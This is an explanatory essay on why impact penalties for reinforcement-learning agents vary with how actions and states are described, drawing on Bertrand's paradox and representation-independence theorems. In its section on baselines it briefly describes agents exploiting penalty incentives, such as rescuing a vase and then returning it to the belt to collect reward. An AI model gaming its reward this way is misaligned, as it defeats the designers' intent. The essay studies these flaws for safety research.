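# Why AI impact penalties depend on how the action space is described

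## Impact penalties, their baselines, and ways to redescribe the same choice

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far its action moves the world from a baseline, such as the world in which the agent did nothing. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The penalty is meant to limit side effects, which are damage the designer never thought to forbid. For example, a reward for carrying a box across a room doesn't account for the vases along the way, and listing every object the robot must not break is impractical in a large world. An impact penalty removes the need for such a list by penalizing change itself.

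Computing an impact penalty requires a description of the situation. Someone has to decide which actions to list, how to group them into menus, how long a time step lasts, and which states of the world to count as different. One situation has many correct descriptions, and some penalties change with the description. The same shove to a vase can then get a small penalty under one description and a large one under another.

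### Decision processes

Nearly all work on impact penalties uses one model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

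At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … have the discounted total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and then following the best available policy, unless the text names another.

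A robot stands in front of a vase on a table. It can leave the vase alone, lift it intact in its gripper, or knock it over, which breaks it permanently. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Leaving the vase alone then has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Lifting it also has a value of 10, since the robot can keep holding the vase or put it back. Knocking it over has a value of 0.

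Leaving is the no-op in this example, the action the designer has designated as doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every agent has such an action and that it "has the same effect as the agent being turned off" for one step. The no-op is then an ordinary entry in the action list, except that it is marked as the no-op. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead adds a table of transition probabilities, separate from the action list, for the world in which nobody deploys the agent, so the baseline value does not depend on what actions the agent has.

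### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna and colleagues write the penalised reward at time t as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where sₜ₊₁ is the state that actually results, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure (the formula that turns the difference between the two into a number) and β sets how heavily the penalty weighs. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that this form covers most proposals in the literature. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to an outright ban because some irreversible changes are part of the job: a robot that may never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette.

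In an invented example, the robot's task is to clear the table. Knocking the vase off is quickest and earns a reward of 1, lifting it earns 0.8 and leaving it earns 0. The baseline is leaving the vase, and the deviation is 0 for leaving, 0.1 for lifting and 1 for knocking. At β = 0.1, the penalised rewards are 0 for leaving, 0.79 for lifting and 0.9 for knocking, so the robot smashes the vase. At β = 1, lifting scores highest, with 0.7. At β = 10, lifting and knocking both score below zero, so the robot stands still. The robot lifts the vase for any β between about 0.22 and 8.

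That range is wide, and a real task may have a narrower one. According to Lindner and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who wrote an early proposal for low-impact AI in 2017, warned that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. Redescription can also shift this range. If a new description multiplied every deviation by ten, the careful robot at β = 1 would become idle, even though the three actions would still rank the same by impact.

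The main proposals differ in what they compare the agent's action with:

- Starting state: the world as it stood when the agent began.
- Never having acted: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- No-op at this step: the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.
- Random action: what one would expect if the agent drew its action by lot.
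- Reachable states: the states the agent could still have got to, and how easily.
- Reference policy: a given probability distribution over actions, from which the agent may depart only within a limit or at a cost.

The entry on reachable states is partly about the deviation measure. Relative reachability is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state, and measuring that loss still requires a baseline state.

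The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because that state can't be restored once the customer has eaten. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline removes this incentive but creates another. If a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline world.

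The no-op at this step avoids both, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) adopted it in *Conservative Agency* for attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in how much reward the agent could still collect for other goals. But it can miss delayed effects. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), describes an agent that drops a vase from a high building. By the time the vase lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Designers therefore usually compare the futures that follow the action and the no-op, with the agent doing nothing for some steps in each. Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash.

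According to Turner and colleagues, each choice of baseline rests on an assumption about why that baseline deserves protection. Choosing the starting state means assuming that the world begins in an arrangement that suits people's aims. Choosing "never having acted" means assuming that processes already under way will produce such an arrangement, and choosing the no-op at this step means assuming that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

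The experiments behind these proposals, from 2018 to 2021, were early and mostly small, with agents moving from square to square in toy environments called gridworlds. More recent work uses the same form of penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply it to language-model agents, penalizing deviations from a designated baseline action. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a harm rate relative to a reference action, which the designer may specify in advance or derive from a baseline policy. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing AI agents' actions much as an insurer would. In that scheme, whether an action has a side effect depends partly on a comparison with a null action or with a no-op that the contract identifies. Penalties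 are still the less common approach for language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects at evaluation time, for instance by replacing real tools with emulated ones and watching for risky actions.

### The vase, described five ways

A redescription changes how the vase problem is written down but not what the robot can bring about. The mildest redescription renames the actions, so that leave, lift and knock become 1, 2 and 3. The new names can even vary with the state. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted.

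An engineer might instead list "knock" twice, once for each of the robot's hands. The menu now has four entries, two of which are duplicate actions, meaning that they have exactly the same effects. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) consider action lists without any overlap to be rare in practice. They studied agents that earn a bonus for acting unpredictably. In their simplest case, two of three actions lead to the same next state. An agent that spreads its choices evenly over the actions reaches that state two-thirds of the time, whereas an even spread over next states would take it there half the time. Their correction adds the probability of an action's duplicates to the action's own probability, which in effect treats them as one action.

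A nested menu splits the choice into stages. The robot first decides whether to leave the vase or touch it, and if it touches the vase, whether to lift or knock it. Game theorists call the reverse operation, merging the stages into one choice, "coalescing moves". *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) begins with a case that has the same structure, in which a player picks x, or picks y and then a or b, and compares it with a single choice among three outcomes. A player who picks x never reaches the choice between a and b, so "x, with a in reserve" and "x, with b in reserve" count as one plan, and both versions of the game offer three plans.

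Battigalli and colleagues prove that two finite games without chance moves give the same map from such plans to outcomes exactly when two operations and their inverses can turn one game into the other. The first operation is coalescing, and the second swaps or merges choices that players make without knowing each other's. The theorem covers what players can bring about but assigns no probabilities to the branches, so it doesn't determine what an even-handed random player would do in either version.

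Time refinement divides each step into shorter ones. Suppose a step lasts a second and the robot now acts every tenth of a second, so that lifting takes ten small actions in a row. The values stay the same only if the discount per small step is the tenth root of 0.9 (about 0.9895), the reward still arrives once a second, and the robot finishes every one-second action it starts. If it can stop a swing after three tenths of a second, it has an option it lacked before, and the refined process is a different problem.

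The last redescription keeps the actions the same but splits a state by a detail nobody cares about. For example, "in pieces" becomes "in pieces with a fly in the room" and "in pieces without a fly in the room". Lindner and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Levinstein's advice against very fine-grained state features, but they add that an advanced system may do better by changing its own features, in which case the designer no longer controls how fine-grained they are.

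### Telling a redescription from a real change

The test is whether a suitable map leads from the more detailed description to the plainer one. Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto introduced such maps in 2001 under the name MDP homomorphisms. In the notation of Rosas, a homomorphism has two parts. The function f_S sends each detailed state to a plain one, and f_A sends each detailed action, given the state, to a plain action. Every plain state and every plain action must have something that maps to it. Writing r̄ and P̄ for the reward and transitions of the plain process, two equations must hold for every state s, action a and plain state u:

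r(s, a) = r̄(f_S(s), f_A(s, a))

P̄(u | f_S(s), f_A(s, a)) = the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all s′ with f_S(s′) = u

So matching actions earn the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each plain state, once we add up the probabilities of the detailed states it covers. In the fly example, if knocking leads to pieces with a fly with probability 0.3 and to pieces without one with probability 0.7, these add up to 1, the probability of pieces in the plain description. For the duplicates, f_A sends both knocks to "knock", and each leads to pieces with probability 1. Renaming is a one-to-one map. A homomorphism differs from a bisimulation, an older notion that compares states one action label at a time, because f_A can depend on the state and can merge actions. A bisimulation can merge states that differ only in the fly, but it cannot merge the knocks made with each hand.

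Homomorphisms also preserve values. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) reports that any policy on the plain process, not just the best one, has the same values at corresponding states as its counterpart on the detailed process.

The nested menu and time refinement do not fit the definition, because one step in the plain process corresponds to several in the detailed one. A natural fix is to treat a finished stretch of behaviour, such as "touch, then knock", as one action with a duration. Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, extend the idea to semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions can take different lengths of time. For the nested menu, we must also either assume that the extra choice takes no time or correct the discount as in time refinement.

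The reward equation can miss side effects. Suppose the task reward depends only on whether the robot reaches the far side of the room, and the vase, whole or broken, never gets in its way. A map that merges "whole" with "in pieces" then satisfies both equations, so by that test a broken vase and an intact one are the same outcome described in two ways. An impact penalty is meant to detect the difference between them. The map must therefore also keep apart the outcomes that matter to somebody, which here are a vase on the table, a vase in the gripper and a vase in pieces.

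Deciding which outcomes those are requires a value judgement that the mathematics does not supply. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) take a similar view of impact in general, since any action rearranges vast numbers of atoms and people care about only some of the changes. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said she thought a measure of side effects probably could not be both useful and independent of what humans want.

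If the robot gains a new action, "glue", which turns the pieces back into a whole vase, no map of the required kind leads from the new process to the old one. In the old process, every action leaves a broken vase broken, so "glue" has nothing to map to. The values also change. Under the reward that gives 1 for each step ending with a whole vase, knocking used to be worth 0. Now the robot can glue the vase back together on the next step, so it loses only one step's reward, and knocking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A penalty on knocking has good reason to fall when the damage becomes repairable, but no such reason to change when the robot's second hand gets a separate entry in the action list.

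### Invariance

A quantity is invariant under a kind of redescription if corresponding actions always get the same number before and after a redescription of that kind, so a claim of invariance has to name the kind. For example, the probability that the robot knocks the vase over when it chooses evenly at random from each menu is 1/3 with three actions, and it is invariant under renaming actions and splitting states. But it rises to 1/2 if "knock" is listed twice, and falls to 1/4 with the nested menu, because the robot has to pick "touch" and then "knock". This is an instance of an old problem with assigning equal chances, whose best-known case is Bertrand's paradox. The value of knocking is invariant under all five kinds of redescription, given a fixed reward that ignores the fly and a discount corrected for any added steps.

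In 2018, Alex Turner listed sixteen properties that an impact measure should have, including a broader requirement that it be "representation-agnostic". If two people represent the world differently but do the same things, with the same effects, they should calculate roughly the same impact. A measure that tracks changes in the identities of objects fails, in Turner's example, because it depends on how one divides the world into objects. Turner didn't limit the requirement to a particular kind of redescription, so read literally, it covers every kind.

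Turner later withdrew the list as a way of grading impact measures. He proposed looking directly at how people get an AI to do what they want, correcting its goal when it goes wrong, and asking which designs do well in that process. Turner therefore no longer holds the standard that would disqualify a penalty for varying with the description, so the case against such a penalty has to rest on how the variation affects the agent's behaviour.

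In 2019 Turner and colleagues rejected empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future observations, as "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Naiff and Goel extended the concern to agents that revise their own model of the world as they learn. Such an agent changes how it describes its situation without anyone asking it to, and its estimate of impact may drift away from what people mean by "impact". In 2023 they found little written on the problem, and suggested formally modeling how a world model becomes more detailed, then using that formal model to check how existing impact measures behave.

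## The principle of indifference: why equal weights need a chosen list of cases

A robot that chooses evenly from its menu of actions knocks the vase over with probability 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how the engineer wrote the menu. Choosing evenly follows the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to cases that we have no reason to tell apart. Jacob Bernoulli formulated it as the "principle of insufficient reason", and John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name. When someone rolls a die, exactly one of six faces ends up on top and we know of nothing that favours any of them, so each gets probability 1/6.

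Applying the principle of indifference requires a list of cases, and the principle doesn't specify which list to use. For a die, the list seems obvious. In other problems, several lists fit the same knowledge equally well but lead to different probabilities.

There are good reasons not to drop the rule altogether. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, considers it a necessary truth. Someone who has equal reason to expect any card from a shuffled pack can't sensibly think the king of hearts is more likely than the ace of spades. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, points out that physicists have relied on the rule to make correct predictions, such as the viscosity of gases.

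### One event, several probabilities

The cube factory example comes from Van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with sides of at most 1 cm, and we know nothing else about them. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 cm? Equal weights over side lengths give 1/2. These are also the cubes whose faces have an area of at most 1/4 cm², out of a possible 1 cm², so equal weights over areas give 1/4. Their volume is at most 1/8 cm³, out of a possible 1 cm³, so equal weights over volumes give 1/8.

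The answers differ because equal steps in volume aren't equal steps in side length. Cubes with sides between 0.9 and 1 cm cover a tenth of the possible lengths but about 27% of the possible volumes (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* uses sides of up to 2 cm, which doesn't change these fractions. Schwarz thinks the tricky part is explaining what makes cases similar enough to deserve equal probability.

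Joseph Bertrand's chord problem is a century older. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a chord at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand found three answers:

| Equal weights over | The chord is longer when | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The angle between the chord and the tangent at one end, from 0° to 90° | the angle is above 60° | 1/3 |
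| The chord's distance from the centre, along a given radius | the distance is below half the radius | 1/2 |
| The position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle | the midpoint lies in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Shackel rules out the third method because every diameter has the same midpoint, so that one point corresponds to infinitely many chords. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, instead asks for a random chord that isn't a diameter. Each method then picks exactly one chord from the same set, and none of the three answers changes. Even if we follow Shackel and drop the third method, the other two give different answers, 1/3 and 1/2.

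Equal weights can give conflicting answers even when the list of cases is very short. Bertrand attributed the problem to having infinitely many possible cases, where he thought "choose at random" doesn't tell anyone what to do. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller ask how probable it is that an object we know nothing about is colourful. If "colourful" is the only term in the vocabulary, there are two cases and the probability is 1/2. Now let the vocabulary contain "red", "blue" and "green", with "colourful" meaning that at least one of them applies. Each term can be true or false, so there are eight combinations, seven of which count as colourful, and the probability is 7/8. If the three colours exclude one another, there are four cases and the probability is 3/4.

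Halpern and Koller get 1/2 and 7/8 from the principle of maximum entropy, which generalises equal weights. Among the distributions that fit what we know, it selects the most even one, meaning the one with the largest entropy, −Σ p log p. With no information, that is the uniform distribution.

A little information doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we learn that half of all birds fly. If the basic terms are "bird" and "flies", there are four combinations, and maximum entropy gives an arbitrary object a probability of 1/2 of being a bird. If the basic terms are "bird" and "flying bird", one combination is impossible, because nothing can be a flying bird without being a bird. Two of the remaining three combinations describe birds, so the probability rises to 2/3.

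Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, call the missing property labelling invariance, which means roughly that relabelling the events should not change their probabilities. They interpret Bertrand's paradox as a proof that equal weights violate this property.

### Jaynes's symmetries

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the chord problem has a unique answer. He noted that Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's size, its position, or the direction from which it is viewed. Two people looking at circles of different sizes therefore have the same problem and the same knowledge, so Jaynes required them to assign the same probabilities. He called this the method of transformation groups, after the mathematical term for a family of changes such as all rotations.

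Jaynes pictures long straws falling on the floor, where a straw that crosses the circle marks out a chord. Let R be the radius of the circle, and let f(r, θ) be the probability density, per unit of area, for the chord's midpoint to lie at distance r from the centre in direction θ. Each symmetry narrows down the possible forms of f.

1. Rotation: the answer can't depend on which way the observer faces, so f depends only on r.
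2. Scale: a straw that crosses a small circle also crosses a larger one around it. Requiring the same form of answer for both leaves f(r) = q·r^(q−2) / (2πR^q), where q is some positive number. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. The angle method, which gave 1/3, has a density of a different shape and drops out.
3. Translation: if the circle moves sideways, the same straw marks out a different chord with a different midpoint. Matching regions of midpoints must have equal probability, and this holds only for q = 1.

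The probability of a long chord is therefore 1/2. The midpoint method corresponds to q = 2 and fails the third step. Jaynes and Charles Tyler also tossed broom straws, from a standing position, onto a circle five inches wide. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses very nearly matched the predicted distribution. Jaynes explained the match by arguing that someone who can't reliably hit the circle surely lacks the skill to produce a different pattern of chords on a circle slightly to the side.

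Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), accepts Jaynes's mathematics but denies that it answers Bertrand's question. The third step needs one straw to cross two circles, so that choosing a chord in the first also chooses one in the second. Bertrand asked only about a chord in a circle, and the link to chords in other circles comes from the straws. According to Shackel, Jaynes solved the straw-tossing problem, which is a special case.

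Drory keeps all three symmetries but changes the physical procedure. In one version, a thrown dart marks the midpoint, and a straw pivots on the dart until the dart is at the middle of the chord. If the circle moves sideways, the midpoint now stays where it is and the chord changes. The translation requirement then makes the density constant, so q = 2 and the probability is 1/4.

In another version, the experimenter spins a needle at the centre to pick a point on the circumference, then spins it again at that point to pick the chord's direction. The problem doesn't say which way the experimenter faces during either spin, so both angles must be evenly spread, and the answer is 1/3. Drory tested this answer with a related procedure, balancing a pointed stick on the circumference and letting it fall. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 releases and marked out a long chord in 123 of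 those 363, a proportion of 0.339.

So each experiment confirms the calculation for its own procedure. Drory concludes that symmetry arguments are useful for finding the right distribution once we know how the chords are produced, but can't determine which procedure "at random" refers to. This seems decisive against Jaynes's claim to a unique answer. Shackel notes that Jaynes had himself conceded that he didn't see how to apply the method to another old puzzle, about a mixture of wine and water in unknown proportions. In that puzzle, equal weights over the ratio of wine to water give different probabilities from equal weights over the ratio of water to wine.

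In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom find that maximum entropy handles the chord problem no better than the principle of indifference, and that it leads to an additional paradox.

### Defending one list

Another reply keeps equal weights but allows them only over a privileged list of cases. The philosopher Franz Brentano tried this in manuscripts of 1915 and 1917 that he never published. He preferred midpoints, because every point inside the circle, apart from the centre, is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The distance method gives longer and shorter chords in the ratio 1:1, but Brentano thought this ratio had to be corrected for how far chords travel when the circle turns. Shorter chords lie further out and travel, on average, three times as far. Correcting the ratio to 1:3 gives a probability of 1/4, which matches the midpoint method. Shackel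 applies the same correction to the angle method, which changes its ratio from 1:2 to 1:6 and gives a probability of 1/7, an answer nobody had reached before. Brentano had used a smaller correction for angles, which also led to 1/4, but he didn't explain where it came from.

Knowing the process that produces the cases might justify choosing one list over another. If a worker at the cube factory blindly sets a dial for side length, equal weights over side lengths look reasonable. But the justification is then a fact about the factory rather than the principle of indifference. Shackel credits van Fraassen with a similar point about the chord, that anyone who knows the method of random choice doesn't need the principle.

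The vocabulary could also determine the list of cases. Halpern and Koller see some merit in this, since people who choose a vocabulary often build in what they know about the world, and machine learning also depends on such built-in assumptions. But they also give a counterexample with two agents: one has sensors for temperature and motion, and the other has sensors for colour and distance. Neither has observed anything yet, though both can talk about the distance to a certain tree. If each agent's sensors determine its list of cases, the two may assign different probabilities to the same distance. They would also have to change their opinions after swapping sensors, despite still having observed nothing.

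A third option is to say that Bertrand's question combines several questions, each with its own answer. Shackel discusses this view in the 2007 article, taking Louis Marinoff as its main defender. He objects that not knowing the method of selection is more ignorance, which the principle is supposed to handle. We could also weight the methods equally. For Bertrand's three methods, the average is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, or about 0.361. But the average depends on which methods we list. If Drory's spinner and falling stick count as two methods, 1/3 enters the average twice, and the result is 17/48, or about 0.354. Shackel argues that Bertrand's paradox returns at the level of methods.

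Shackel (2024) proposes a solution in *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference*, a book with the same title as the earlier article. He derives limits on where the principle applies from a more general principle about knowledge, and describes the result as in the spirit of Bertrand's own view. Such limits could explain why the chord problem has no answer. But if they apply only to infinite sets of cases, they don't help with the colours, where the longest list has eight entries.

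### Walley's sets of probabilities

As Halpern and Koller describe it, the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996 to represent ignorance by a set of starting distributions, all of them Dirichlet densities, rather than by a single probability. His proposal deals with observations that each fall into one of several categories, such as the colour of a marble drawn from a bag.

A Dirichlet density works like a stock of imaginary earlier draws. Suppose there are s imaginary marbles, a share t of them red. If n out of N real draws have been red, the probability that the next marble is red is (n + s·t)/(N + s). Walley lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so the probability becomes a range from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s).

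With s = 1 and three red marbles in ten draws, the probability of red ranges from 3/11 to 4/11. As long as s is fixed, this range is the same whether we sort the other marbles into one category or twenty. A single starting distribution with one imaginary marble for each category gives different probabilities for the same draws, depending on the categories. The probability of red is 4/12, or about 0.33, with the categories "red" and "not red", and 4/14, or about 0.29, with four colours.

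Halpern and Koller report that Walley's approach is independent of the representation within its area of application. The method is least informative before the first draw, when its range for the probability of red runs from 0 to 1, so it can't give a single number to anyone who needs one then. Halpern and Koller's theorems show why no other method could do much better.

### Why full invariance leaves so little

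An inference procedure, in Halpern and Koller's sense, starts from a knowledge base, a collection of statements about probabilities. It keeps some or all of the distributions that fit those statements and concludes whatever is true in every distribution it has kept. Logical entailment keeps them all, so it concludes only what the knowledge base guarantees. Maximum entropy keeps only the most even distribution, so it concludes much more.

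A redescription is a map from events in one vocabulary to events in another. It must preserve "or" and "not", and it must be faithful, which means that one event implies another in the old vocabulary exactly when the corresponding events do in the new one. Mapping "colourful" to "red, blue or green" is faithful, but mapping two unrelated statements to a single new one isn't, because it adds the information that they are equivalent. A procedure is representation independent if it reaches corresponding conclusions under every faithful map.

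Suppose the colours are mutually exclusive and a representation-independent procedure, given no information, assigns "colourful" a probability of 1/2.

1. Map "colourful" to "red", and "colourless" to "blue, green or colourless". The map is faithful, so "red" must get 1/2.
2. Similar maps give "blue" and "green" 1/2 each.
3. The three colours exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

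The argument works for any other number strictly between 0 and 1. Under the original map from "colourful" to "red, blue or green", the three colours together have the same probability as each one alone, which is possible for exclusive events only if that probability is 0. Applying the same argument to "colourless" rules out 0 as well. Weaker conclusions also fail. For example, if the procedure implied only that "colourful" has a probability above 0.1, a vocabulary with ten exclusive colours would give each colour more than 0.1, for a total above 1.

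Halpern and Koller's theorem covers every knowledge base that consists only of facts held as certain. From such facts, a representation-independent procedure can give an event probability 1 if the facts imply it and probability 0 if they rule it out. For any other event, it can conclude at most that the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Entailment alone allows any probability from 0 to 1 inclusive, so the procedure can add only that the probability is not exactly 0 or 1. Halpern and Koller call such a procedure "essentially entailment".

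The theorem doesn't extend to knowledge bases that contain probabilities. Halpern and Koller give an odd counterexample, a procedure that turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise concludes only what the knowledge base entails. It is representation independent, but nobody would want to use it. A 1995 version of their paper claimed the result for all knowledge bases, given a minimal requirement to ignore irrelevant information. They withdrew the claim after Manfred Jaeger showed in 1996 that a procedure of this kind refutes it.

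To get the result for all knowledge bases, Halpern and Koller need a stronger condition, which they call robustness. A robust procedure doesn't change its conclusions about a subject when it receives information that logically rules out nothing about that subject. Suppose there are three sealed envelopes, and a robust procedure concludes that each has a probability above 0.4 of containing a prize. We then learn from a note that at most one of them does. For any single envelope, every probability from 0 to 1 is still possible, so the procedure must keep all three conclusions. But the three probabilities then add up to more than 1.2, while the note implies a total of at most 1. Halpern and Koller prove that every robust procedure is essentially entailment, whatever the knowledge base. The example also suggests that robustness is too strong as a rule for ignoring irrelevant information, since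 most people would consider the note relevant.

Treating two things as independent when nothing connects them is a milder way to ignore irrelevant information, but it also conflicts with representation independence. In one example, we know that the first of two coins lands heads with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and we know nothing about the second. If the coins are independent, they match with a probability of at least 1/3, however biased the second coin is.

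We can replace the second coin with a four-position dial and map "the coins match" to "the dial is at position 1". This map is faithful and leaves heads and tails on the first coin unchanged, so a representation-independent procedure must therefore give position 1 a probability of at least 1/3. The same applies to positions 2, 3 and 4, which brings the total to at least 4/3, but probabilities can't total more than 1. People value maximum entropy for treating unconnected things as independent, and its dependence on vocabulary comes with that feature.

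### Invariance under chosen changes

Halpern and Koller propose deciding which redescriptions are reasonable and requiring answers to stay the same only under those. They would let someone refine "colourful" into "red, blue or green", but see no reason to demand the same answers after someone has mapped "red" to "sparrow".

The procedure starts with a set of probability distributions for each vocabulary. When a new fact comes in, it updates each distribution by ordinary conditioning. When the new information is about probabilities, it replaces each distribution with the nearest one that fits, as measured by relative entropy. The procedure is provably invariant under a given map exactly when the starting sets correspond, meaning that every distribution in one set has a partner in the other that gives corresponding events the same probabilities. Updating preserves this match, so only the starting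 sets need to be checked.

The size of the starting set controls the trade-off. If it contains only the uniform distribution, the result is maximum entropy, and the probabilities of the old cases stay the same when each splits into the same number of new ones. Splitting both "colourful" and "colourless" into three shades leaves the probability of "colourful" at 3/6, or 1/2, but splitting only "colourful" raises it to 3/4.

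At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution that gives no possible event a probability of 0 or 1. The procedure is then invariant under all faithful maps, but it is essentially entailment. Between these extremes, Halpern and Koller use all the distributions that treat separate attributes, such as colour and size, as independent. This keeps the default of independence, and the conclusions don't change when someone refines the descriptions of colour and size separately or lists the two in a different order. Maps that mix colour with size can still change the conclusions.

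### From vocabularies to action lists

These theorems are about inference, and an impact penalty isn't an inference. A designer can choose a distribution over actions as a baseline without claiming that anyone should believe it. The theorems therefore apply to action lists only by analogy, where the list corresponds to the vocabulary.

The argument about colours has a close counterpart, though. Suppose a designer wants a rule that assigns probabilities to any list of actions, ignores the actions' names, and gives an action the same probability however finely the list divides up the others. If the list is "knock" and "don't knock", knocking must get 1/2, because the rule ignores names. Lifting gets 1/2 in the same way from "lift" and "don't lift", and so does leaving from "leave" and "touch". In the full list of leave, lift and knock, each action would keep its 1/2 and the probabilities would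 add up to 3/2, so no such rule exists. The uniformly random policy ignores names, so the probability it gives an action must sometimes change when the list divides up the other actions differently.

Some changes to the list leave the probability of knocking the same. If the engineer lists each of the three actions once for each hand, two of the six entries are knocks, so the probability is still 1/3.

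A designer could also follow Walley and use a set of distributions over actions as the baseline. Suppose the penalty for knocking the vase is 1 minus the baseline probability of breaking it. If the set contains every distribution, the penalty can be anything from 0 to 1, however the actions are described. The robot then has no guidance until someone narrows the set or picks a value in that range.

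The correction by Baram and colleagues merges actions that have the same effects, which amounts to defending one list of actions. When "knock" appears twice, merging brings the probability of knocking back to 1/3. But the result depends on which effects count as the same. Suppose the robot's left hand scares off the fly more often than its right. If the description includes the fly, the two knocks have different effects, so they count as separate actions and the probability of knocking returns to 1/2.

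## The random-action baseline: the learned arrow of time

A designer who doesn't want to single out one action as "doing nothing" can compare the agent with one that acts at random. Random actions break vases and almost never mend them, so states with more broken vases tend to come later. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) built an impact penalty on this asymmetry in *Learning the Arrow of Time*. They train a function h, which gives each state a number, to rise over time as an agent acts at random. A step that raises h is then probably hard to undo, so the agent is penalized for taking it.

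### Training h on random runs

Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states that an agent with policy π passes through in one run. The first ingredient is

J(h) = the average of h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ), over time steps and over runs of π

and the method picks the h that maximises J(h) + λ·T(h). J alone has no maximum, because doubling h doubles J. The regulariser T holds h down, for example by subtracting its squared size, and λ sets how firmly. The penalised reward is

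rₜ − β · max{h(sₜ) − h(sₜ₋₁), 0}

The penalty counts only increases in h, so the agent is penalized for breaking a vase but not rewarded for mending one. Once h is trained, computing the penalty requires no baseline state or model of what would have happened otherwise.

The learned h depends on π, the policy that generates the training runs. If those runs came from a workshop for kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, they would show broken vases becoming whole. h would then rise with every repair, and the penalty would apply to mending. Rahaman and colleagues call policies that reduce disorder in this way "demonic", after Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules so that disorder decreases. Ideally, they would average over all possible policies with equal weight, since very few of them mend anything. Nobody can compute that average for an interesting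 environment, so they use a single policy that picks every action with equal probability. They expect demonic policies to be too intricate for random actions to carry out, so h should reflect the environment and not "the peculiarities of a particular agent".

They admit that random agents explore complicated environments badly. *ICLR Rebuttals*, a set of replies to conference reviewers, suggests gathering data with a policy that explores more and correcting for the difference afterwards. The correction would still aim to recover the random policy's h, so the action list would matter as much as before.

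### What h picked up in the experiments

The main side-effect experiment uses a 7 × 7 grid in which each square holds a vase with probability 1/2. The agent destroys a vase by entering its square. Rahaman and colleagues trained a small neural network on 4,096 random runs of 128 steps. On a fresh run, h jumped by roughly the same amount each time the agent broke a vase and otherwise stayed level. The network had in effect learned to count broken vases, although nothing in its training marked vases as important.

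They then trained two agents to reach a goal within 30 steps. Both gained 1 for each step towards the goal and lost 1 for each step away, with small deductions for time. The second agent was also penalised for increases in h, with β = 4. A rise below 5,000 counted as 0 and anything larger as 1. Over 100 test episodes at each stage of training, the penalised agent broke fewer vases but reached the goal less often. Some of that drop may have been unavoidable, since nobody had checked that a route without vases existed.

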